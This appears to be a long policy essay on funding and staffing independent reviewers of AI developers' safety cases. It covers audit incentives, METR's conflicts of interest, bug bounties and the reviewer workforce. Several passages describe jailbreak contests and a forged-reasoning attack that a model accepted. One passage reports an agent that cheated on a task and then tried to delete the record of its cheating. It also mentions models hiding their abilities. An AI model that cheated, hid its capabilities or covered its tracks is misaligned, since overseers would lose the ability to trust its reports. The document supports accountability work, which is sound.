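The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

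The auditors evidently knew how to measure smoke, since they did it much better once honest reporting no longer lost them work. But the experiment made all the changes at once, so it provides little evidence of what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

### What would have to be true for AI

In Gujarat, plants could not opt out of audits. A central pool for AI would need similar backing, from a law or an agreement that developers could not easily leave. Otherwise, a developer assigned a strict reviewer could withdraw.

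Back-checks also need something that a second person can measure. A technician can put a new probe in the same chimney, and a second team can similarly check an AI reviewer's finding that the filter was off for a weekend or that nine of eleven tests overlapped. A judgement that a risk is "low" cannot be checked this way, because two honest teams might disagree, and their disagreement would not show which team had been careless.

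Back-checks of the factual findings could still do a lot of good, even on a small scale. Suppose a review contains 30 checkable findings, of which the reviewer has softened 5 to please the company, and an unconnected team re-examines 3 chosen at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the softened findings is

1 − (25/30 × 24/29 × 23/28) ≈ 0.43

If the same thing happened in four reviews, the chance of catching the reviewer at least once would be about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and they assume that the second team recognises a softened finding when it sees one. But they show why a reviewer who expects to do this work for years would have a strong reason to be accurate.

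Random assignment requires reviewers who are roughly interchangeable, and AI has few of them. A specialist in biological weapons assigned at random to judge an argument about scheming would be independent but not very useful. Central payment would not give reviewers knowledge they lack. Gujarat's auditors mostly lacked a reason to report what they could measure, whereas an honest AI reviewer may not know how to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

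The plants probably cut their emissions because they expected accurate reports to have consequences. If a developer can publish a damning review and carry on as before, better reviewers will leave the public better informed but may not change the developer's behaviour.

Central payment looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat model to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring in the founding members and provide the first money. Reviewers would then depend less on any one company, but they might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole. The fund would be closer to the Gujarat model if people outside the industry decided which reviewers to fund and which company each one reviewed.

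Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection, though the team doing the work may feel less secure. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

### The rules evaluators follow now

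METR has gone further than Accenture in limiting its financial ties to AI companies. It relies on donations, mainly from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies.

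The exception is free use of the companies' models, and METR relies on a significant amount of it for evaluations, research and engineering. Some free use is hard to avoid because testing a model requires running it. Free use for general research is closer to a subsidy, since METR would otherwise have to pay for it or do less. Readers could judge how much this matters if METR published the value of the free use it received from each company alongside its budget.

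When Anthropic admitted METR's team in October, it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition on operational dependence could be hard to meet. An evaluator that uses free access to Claude for most of its data analysis would have to change how it works if Anthropic withdrew that access.

Evaluators can also set terms together. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the independence, access and transparency a third-party evaluation needs. If evaluators all hold to a common standard, a developer who dislikes one evaluator's terms cannot get easier ones from another. But each evaluator has some reason to depart from the standard, because accepting weaker terms may win it the contract.

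### Gyges's case against METR

Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators, naming METR as an example and citing banking, where government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not play a comparable role.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and so might one whose boss had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the accountants' standard.

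Gyges then argues that METR's money is less separate from Anthropic than it looks. METR's free use of models is probably worth millions of dollars. The two are also linked through donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

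Staff size is another problem. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. In Gyges's view, METR has too few people even to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone control it.

Anthropic can withdraw its invitation, and METR's staff know they could lose their access if they "don't play nice". A bank, by contrast, cannot expel its government supervisor, whose findings can lead to prosecutions. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers of oversight, but chose not to.

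### How well the criticism holds up

METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that people should not regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and with no right or duty to publish its findings. METR's right to publish has improved a great deal since then. Still, METR's disclaimer is a better defense of its own honesty than of Anthropic's comparison with banking, which Gyges blames METR for not publicly correcting.

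METR's conduct since the essay appeared in September is a better reply. In November, METR publicly criticised both Anthropic's redactions and the company's wording about how much AI had sped up its research, which a reviewer mainly concerned with pleasing its hosts would not have done.

Those episodes are good evidence against the charge that METR's reviews merely provide cover, but they do not settle whether its friendships affect its overall verdicts. METR has agreed every time that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right, or METR may share its blind spots because the two have colleagues and an intellectual background in common. Reading more of METR's reviews can't show which explanation is right. To find out, a reviewer without those ties would have to examine the same unredacted evidence.

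The staffing objection is partly correct. The acceleration study took a small team months and tentatively answered one large question. A team of that size cannot monitor a company with thousands of employees. It can examine a few important claims thoroughly, as an auditor does with a vertical slice, but in that case Anthropic should not present the team's work as continuous oversight. Accenture could supply many more people, but Anthropic would be paying it.

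Gyges is right about revocable access. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and expelling METR after a harsh report would look terrible. The risk of embarrassment is a deterrent, but it works best when the company cares about its reputation and people are paying attention, and it would probably be weakest when the company most wanted to hide something.

Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This would cost little compared with the value of METR's credibility, and would replace the phrase "strong social ties" with something more exact, such as how many of Anthropic's reviewers have close friends or former partners at the company.

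### Safe harbour for outside researchers

An invited reviewer has a contract, but most critics don't. Suppose a graduate student tries to repeat the chatbot developer's test by typing in several thousand requests for help with a biological weapon. The student looks like an attacker to the developer, which may close the student's account, ending the research, or threaten to sue for breach of its terms of service.

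A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who test a system in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in their 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The company would agree not to take legal action against good-faith safety research (the legal part) and not to suspend the researchers' accounts (the technical part). In return, researchers would follow rules such as telling the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

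A company can more easily promise not to take legal action against researchers than promise not to suspend their accounts. If it must leave an account open whenever the owner claims to be a researcher, attackers will make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers. This would help protect researchers and also give the company less control over who its critics are.

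Independent researchers matter partly because they don't need a company's invitation. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objects to the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that chooses all its outside graders has only partly solved that problem. However, a safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to training data or internal documents, so they could test the chatbot's behaviour but not most of the safety case.

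### Whistleblower rules

Employees can see those documents, but they can lose their jobs for sharing them. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

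As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks from being punished by the developer for reporting concerns. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

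An outside reviewer such as METR is not on that list, and most of what a reviewer needs does not qualify as a report of danger. For example, an engineer might explain that one team runs its agents through a different tool. The engineer may not think anyone has done anything wrong, but the fact could still undermine the safety case. Employees depend mainly on the company's own rules for conversations like this.

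### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, and said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that the company told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

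Balesni was working across companies to preserve the ability to monitor what AI models are doing. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three say that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Wang says she was told that she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

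In the letter, the three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's newest models to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that the company's policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and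 denied any retaliation. But OpenAI did not say which policies they had broken or what information they had mishandled.

The public evidence doesn't establish which side is right. A company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, and an employee can be sincere about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI's "clear policies" are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the company was still writing them. Anyone who could see the dated policies, the messages to METR and the managers' approvals could probably resolve much of the dispute.

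The researchers feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and announced a new METR assessment on 16 November. But it limits which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to without first involving the company. No public evidence connects that rule to the dismissals, and OpenAI might have adopted it anyway.

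Whoever was right, employees who hear that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and don't know what he did wrong, will find it safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without disclosing anything about the three. Before each review, it could give staff a written list of what they may share with the reviewer, name a person who can approve anything else, and promise not to punish anyone for a disclosure that person approved. It could also let the board's Safety and Security Committee examine the evidence before dismissing anyone over contact with a reviewer.

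## Paying critics to find flaws

Suppose the chatbot's developer pays an outside reviewer $40,000 for two weeks' work on its safety case. On the ninth day, the reviewer wonders whether an attacker could split a weapons project into fifty harmless-looking questions. Testing the idea would take another week, which the contract doesn't cover. If the attack works, the developer will have to delay its release and may hire someone else next time. Many reviewers would test the idea anyway, but they would do so at their own expense, when they could drop it and earn the same fee.

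The Gujarat experiment paid auditors more when their readings matched a second measurement. A critic of a safety case looks for flaws that may not exist, so there is often no reading to compare with a second one. The obvious alternative is to pay critics for the flaws they find.

### How large a reward has to be

Suppose a thorough search of the chatbot's safety case costs a critic $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw (both figures are invented). A lone critic would break even on average with a reward of $200,000 ($20,000 / 0.1), so the search is worthwhile only if the reward is larger.

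If five critics search independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If they compete for one prize, each can expect to win an average of about 8.2 percent of its value, which is a fifth of the prize in those 41 percent of cases. The break-even prize is therefore about $244,000 (20,000 / 0.082). This is 22 percent more than with one searcher, and the chance of finding the flaw is roughly four times as high. However, the sponsor's average bill rises from $20,000 to $100,000, because the sponsor is in effect paying for five searches instead of one.

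The critics also have to look in different places. If all five had the same training and found exactly the same flaws, the chance of success would stay at 10 percent and the break-even prize would rise to $1 million. A sponsor would do better to recruit a biologist, a burglar alarm engineer and a former fraud investigator than five people who have all worked on jailbreaks.

A large reward also attracts people who have found nothing. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1 bogus claim in 20 and wrongly rejects 1 real flaw in 5. A lone critic who finds a flaw now collects only 80 percent of the time, so the break-even reward rises from $200,000 to $250,000. A bogus claim then earns $12,500 on average ($250,000 / 20) and takes almost no effort to write.

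A $15,000 penalty for each rejected claim would turn that gain into an average loss of $1,750 (12,500 − 0.95 × 15,000). An honest critic with a real flaw would pay the penalty one time in five, which raises the break-even reward only slightly, to $253,750. The judge's mistakes matter far more. If the judge rejected half of all real flaws, the break-even reward would be $415,000, and bogus claims would be profitable again at that reward.

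The calculations assume that critics know when their claims are false. Many will be honestly mistaken, so the penalty should apply only to claims with no reasonable basis. Otherwise a critic who is fairly sure of a serious flaw might not report it.

Higher rewards seem to attract good critics, at least in software security. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security holes. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the programme then received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of 37 percent. They could not firmly attribute the overall rise to the money, but the number of high-value bugs also rose. A few very productive researchers joined, though the number of new researchers did not grow, and veterans turned to more valuable targets. Someone also has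 to read the reports, and most of those sent to Google's programmes lead to no bug.

### Five ways to pay

Bug bounties are only one model. The table shows how five schemes could work for a safety case.

| Scheme | Who could pay | What counts as a flaw | Who could judge | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on defeaters | The developer or a shared fund | A specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or some evidence | A panel with a published severity scale | Critics split one flaw into several |
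| Prize for the best counter-case | A foundation or government | A full argument that the developer's conclusion is unjustified | A panel that compares the entries | Critics write to suit the judges' tastes |
| Standing grant | A foundation or government | Whatever the critic thinks matters most | The funder, at renewal | The critic does little, or avoids subjects that annoy the funder |
| Two opposing teams | The developer, through a third party | A weakness that survives the other team's reply | Whoever must decide on the release | Each team hides evidence that helps the other |
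| Award for insiders | Government, out of fines | A false statement by the developer | A regulator or court | An employee waits for a small fault to become a large one |

A bounty on defeaters needs to pay more for serious ones, so that critics gain little by reporting trivial faults. The University of Bern's *ERROR*, a programme that pays investigators to find mistakes in scientific papers, pays more for worse errors. The chatbot's developer could similarly pay $500 for a miscounted refusal and $250,000 for a route to a weapon that the case had missed.

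Standing grants remove the financial risk for critics. In the example, a lone critic loses $20,000 nine times out of ten, which few individuals can afford. A critic with a grant can spend three months on a suspicion that leads nowhere and still be paid. METR, which relies mainly on donations, is probably the closest example in AI. The drawback is that a grant is also a flat fee, so it pays the same whether or not the critic finds a flaw, although the funder, unlike the developer, loses nothing when the critic finds one.

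Two opposing teams cost more than one critic, and Schwenk's meta-analysis found no clear overall advantage for debate over a single devil's advocate. Two teams may still be worth the money when the dispute is about judgement, such as whether a risk is "low" or "very low", because each side has to answer the other's best points. The teams would need equal access to the evidence. If only the defending team could read the company's messages, it would win some arguments even when it was wrong.

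Awards for insiders already exist in finance. Under American securities law, a whistleblower whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. On a $20 million fine, that would be $2 million to $6 million, far more than any AI bounty pays. An award that large might persuade an engineer to risk a career, while legal protection from retaliation may not be enough on its own.

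But this kind of award pays people for reporting false statements, and a bad safety argument may not contain any. For example, Anthropic's public wording about how much AI had sped up its research was misleading but consistent with its private estimate, so an employee who reported it would probably have received nothing.

### Most programmes reward breaking a model

Developers pay critics mainly to find security holes and jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that there was a $15,000 reward and that nobody fully succeeded. The reward may have been too small to attract the best attackers, which would weaken the result as evidence for the safeguard. If one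 participant had won the $15,000, the group would have earned about $5 an hour on average.

Anthropic ran a public challenge in February 2025, with a top prize of $20,000. In one week, one of the 339 teams and individuals passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. The earlier test used a prototype, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

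Rewards for universal jailbreaks have since risen. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for one that extracts detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000, and the company raised its reward to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies select participants from applicants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

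OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems, mostly harm caused by its AI agents. Quinn reports that it pays up to $7,500. Reporting a security hole can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), so a skilled hacker who works for money will look for security holes instead.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings under the safety bounty by mid-2026. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The critic thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't rule out that it was being stingy.

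The largest prize fund was OpenAI's $500,000 for finding new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. More than 600 teams entered, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the prize-winner ndurner, describes another winning entry, which added forged reasoning about an invented policy to the user's request. The model accepted the forged reasoning. The judges included people from Anthropic, Apollo Research and AISI as well as OpenAI, a sensible precaution against favouritism. But OpenAI launched the contest at the same time as the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the contestants' findings could not have stopped the release.

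Government money has gone to similar work. AISI backed a contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which contestants tried to make AI agents misbehave. The contest ranked them by the number of distinct breaks and then by speed. The top five each had 924 breaks. The highest earner among the top ten received about $9,300.

Contestants look for whatever the rules reward. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, and listed "viral potential" among its criteria. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) reports that the group received 295 submissions and gave nine awards of $250 to $1,000. In the winning entry, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. Entrants could keep adjusting their prompts until the agent misbehaved, so the collection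 shows what agents can do but not how often they do it.

Developers also give grants to outside researchers. OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme received more than a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The projects covered subjects such as automated cyber defence, not the company's own arguments about risk.

### Rewards for breaking an argument

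No AI developer appears to offer a public reward for showing that its safety argument is wrong. The best examples of paying for criticism of an argument come from charities and foundations.

GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, held a contest in 2022 for critiques of its calculations. It received 49 entries and paid two first prizes of $20,000, eight of $5,000, and $500 to everyone else whose critique could have made a material difference. One of its researchers extracted 100 separate suggestions from the entries and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each. The prizes came to $99,500, or just under $1,000 per suggestion, which is cheap for outside review.

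The contest had a modest effect on GiveWell's decisions. GiveWell expected one of the winning entries to change its estimate for a water treatment programme by roughly 5 to 10 percent, and did not expect the contest to add or remove any recommended charity. An unsolicited critique a few months earlier had a larger effect. Three researchers had argued that GiveWell overstated the lasting benefits of treating children for worms, and GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30 percent as a result. It later gave their institute $20,000. A developer could likewise reward good unsolicited criticism, which would encourage people to look for flaws outside the terms of any contest.

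GiveWell also learned from critics who were wrong. Some misunderstood how it presented its work and proposed changes very close to what it was already doing. A penalty for honest mistakes would have discouraged those entries.

A closer example is a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Several winners argued that the risk was lower than many people feared.

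The foundation gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament whose results the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its views. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work. This is an encouraging example of a funder paying a critic whose findings it didn't control, though the foundation had no product waiting for release.

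These contests rewarded critics for persuading the judges. *Announcing a contest*, which invited criticism of the effective altruism movement, said judges would ask how much an entry had changed their minds about something important. Judging criticism of a safety case this way would be dangerous if the judges worked for the developer, because the people hardest to persuade would decide whether the critic got paid.

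### Small faults and friendly judges

Bounties favour faults that someone can demonstrate and fix. In 2023, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its original bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Its newer safety bounty accepts some of these issues, but an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). By that standard, a trick that got past the chatbot's safeguards 1 time in 20 would earn nothing, even though that is 500 times the rate the safety case allows.

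It is even harder to set a bounty for doubts about a whole argument. If outside testing can never show that a system is safe enough, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case argued, that matters more than any jailbreak. But a judge might reasonably question paying $200,000 to the first person who wrote it down. A sponsor could pay bounties for specific defeaters and give grants to people who think about the argument as a whole. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes an earlier suggestion that bounties could also pay for valuable information when no immediate fix exists.

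The judge is the other weak point. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks deserve payment by its "sole criteria and discretion". It has some reason to be fair, since attackers who feel cheated will stop reporting jailbreaks. A jailbreak is also easy to check, because the model either answers the questions or doesn't. A judge has much more freedom to dismiss an objection to an inference in a safety case. A developer judging its own case also has a motive to do so, because accepting a fatal objection means paying the critic and perhaps delaying the release.

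Open Philanthropy considered outside judges and decided against them. Schukraft explained that it wanted the entries to change its own thinking, and that an outsider would have found it harder to represent its point of view. That is a good reason when the sponsor mainly wants to learn. But a developer's safety case also has to satisfy the public, so people the developer didn't choose should judge objections to the case and publish their reasons for rejecting any that seemed serious.

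Secrecy can make a bounty counterproductive. *AI Safety Bounties*, a report from Rethink Priorities, warns that people who would have published striking examples of AI risk anyway may keep them private in exchange for a reward. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. There is a good case for this restriction when jailbreaks involve biological weapons, but a flaw in a safety argument rarely helps an attacker, so a bounty for finding such flaws could let critics publish much sooner.

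*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* acknowledges that public criticism may discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. A bounty would add to that risk, because a company that published a detailed argument would give paid critics more to attack than a rival that published a vague one. The sponsor could reduce the advantage of being vague by also paying critics who show that a developer has left out something its argument needs.

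## How many qualified reviewers exist and how many are needed

Better pay will produce more challenge only if enough people can do the work. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, thinks there are too few. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow several times larger but could not find the staff. A Chinese report of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that METR had 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

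### What a team has to know

A team that challenges a safety case like the chatbot's needs at least seven skills:

- Model evaluation, to notice that the chatbot failed a test only because someone prompted it badly.
- Alignment research, to judge whether training could have taught a model to hide its reasoning.
- Security, to work out how a thief might copy the model.
- Biology, to tell a dangerous answer from one in any textbook.
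- Statistics, to see that eleven overlapping tests may be worth only three.
- Safety engineering, to ask which hazards the developer left out.
- Interviewing, to get an engineer to mention something that nobody wrote down.

Hardly anyone has expertise in all seven subjects, so reviewers work in teams. Somebody on the team has to understand enough of each subject to combine the answers. Otherwise, a biologist may confirm that the test questions were hard and a statistician may confirm that there were enough of them, without either noticing that the testers used an old version of the chatbot.

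A reviewer who holds a developer's secrets also has to protect them. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer and harsh critic of METR, estimates that the key attackers stole from METR in March led to the loss of about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. Ottenheimer also reports in *METR DFIR Role* (2026) that METR has since advertised for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. METR has to spread such costs over a few dozen employees, rather than the thousands at a bank or an accounting firm.

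People usually learn the rarest of these skills by working at a developer, because only a few companies train the most capable models and it is hard to learn from the outside how a training run goes wrong. Barnes came from OpenAI, and so did the senior economist METR hired in 2025. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

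### How many people there are

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. Not all 25 are free to review safety arguments, because some develop new tests for models that have become too capable for the old ones to measure. In a 2026 job advert, METR wrote that its best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, was "close to saturation". It added that it needs the capacity to run many more evaluations than it has in the past.

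The review teams working inside developers are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI for four months. Those twelve people are a large part of the world's publicly known capacity for this work, although Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and METR's team at OpenAI add to it.

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. If each had as many technical staff as METR lists, they would have 300 in total, which is a rough upper limit on the number of nonprofit reviewers. The true number who could review a safety case is probably much lower, because some members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, mainly do other work. The estimate excludes government institutes and commercial firms. It also counts everyone with technical skills, though perhaps only a few dozen people have led a review of a developer's safety argument.

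METR's pay has risen as it competes for these people. An earlier version of its jobs page listed $158,000 to $276,000 for research engineers and scientists, and up to $420,000 for senior ones. The top of the range for the new security post is 38 percent higher than the senior maximum, though the jobs are different. Developers can also offer shares, which METR cannot do as a nonprofit, so its offer may be worth much less even when it matches a developer's salary.

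Funding has grown faster than staff. In late 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. According to a news digest on the job site Simplify, METR has since raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

### How many are needed

The number of reviewers needed depends on what they are supposed to do. The two estimates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

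If five developers each published three risk reports a year, and each report covered four kinds of risk, there would be 60 reviews a year (5 × 3 × 4). If each review took four person-months, about as long as the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, all 60 would take 240 person-months, or 20 full-time posts.

Now suppose that reviewers work inside the developers all year, with six people for each kind of risk at each company. That takes 120 people (5 × 4 × 6).

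Three reports a year is a realistic figure. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and a bill in the Massachusetts legislature would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, according to Irwin. The other assumptions are less certain, and changing them has a large effect:

| Arrangement | Full-time posts |
|---|---|
| 60 reviews a year, one person-month each | 5 |
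| 60 reviews a year, four person-months each | 20 |
| 60 reviews a year, as much work each as METR's acceleration study | 32 |
| Six people inside each developer, covering all four risks | 30 |
| Six people inside each developer for each risk | 120 |

The first row estimates the effort needed for a quick reading of the document, assuming two people spend two weeks on it. The third row uses METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, which took about 6.3 person-months.

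The estimates depend most on whether reviewers stay all year and, if they do, how many risks one team can cover. If a team of six covers every risk at a company, the larger estimate falls from 120 reviewers to 30, no more than thorough periodic reviews would require. But the team would then have only one or two people on each subject, whereas Apollo has assigned all six of its people at OpenAI to a single question.

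All of these figures are probably too low, because they are based on reviewers spending all twelve months of the year on reviews, with no holidays and no time to invent new tests. If reviewers spent half their time on research and administration, the estimates would double to 40 and 240. Having a second team check a sample of the reviews would require even more people.

Filling twenty posts, five for each kind of risk, is feasible, since METR alone employs more than twenty technical staff. Finding the right mix of specialists is harder, because METR's staff mostly study misaligned models and automated research and cannot fill the five posts in biology. Continuous presence on the larger scale would need 30 specialists in each kind of risk, and it is doubtful that 30 experienced reviewers of biological risk arguments exist outside the developers and governments.

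The cost would be modest by the industry's standards. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 20 posts would cost $9.3 million a year and 120 would cost $56 million. Reviewers on METR's top salaries would cost considerably more. But even at double the rate, 120 posts would cost just over a quarter of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation.

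### Training, secondments and pooling

Irwin reports that training new reviewers may take longer than many supporters of compulsory audits realise. In the review of DeepMind's scheming case, a week's study of the formal method did not make up for inexperience. Learning to recognise which part of an argument looks wrong takes longer than learning to draw the argument as a tree, even with a course.

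New reviewers therefore need practice on real cases. A training programme could give them old risk reports and let them compare their objections with METR's published ones. METR has also used paid trial work to find recruits. On an earlier jobs page, it offered a bounty for building test tasks and said it might consider people who did especially well for a full-time role.

On a secondment, someone works for another organisation for a few months and then goes back. The closest thing to evidence for secondments to developers is METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, which uncovered new weaknesses. Such visits also teach the visitor how a developer's systems work. Seconding a developer's engineer to a reviewer is riskier. An engineer who joins for six months knows a great deal, but could hold back criticism because they will soon return to a manager who may have read the review.

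Reviewing organisations can also pool their staff, as METR and Redwood Research did for the Hugging Face investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. It also proposes an accreditation programme with endorsements for each specialty, so that a biologist could qualify to judge biological risk without expertise in the others.

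Pooling experts moves them to where they are most useful but doesn't increase their number. Sharing tools saves more labour. For example, METR published a collection of records in which AI models misbehave in ways that could spoil a test, and AISI used it to measure how well different monitors catch such behaviour. But if every reviewer uses the same collection, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires more reviewers.

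### Consultancies and safety engineers

Large consultancies could supply people fastest. Accenture, Anthropic's first partner, can move staff between projects as needed. Anthropic also values the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could help answer questions such as whether a company's customers run the chatbot with its filter on.

A consultancy may not have many people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. If it doesn't, it will have to train them or hire them, perhaps from METR and Apollo. Spending a billion dollars on hiring would raise salaries more than it raised the number of reviewers. QinetiQ was also a large technology company, but its involvement in the Nimrod safety case did not prevent the loss of the aircraft.

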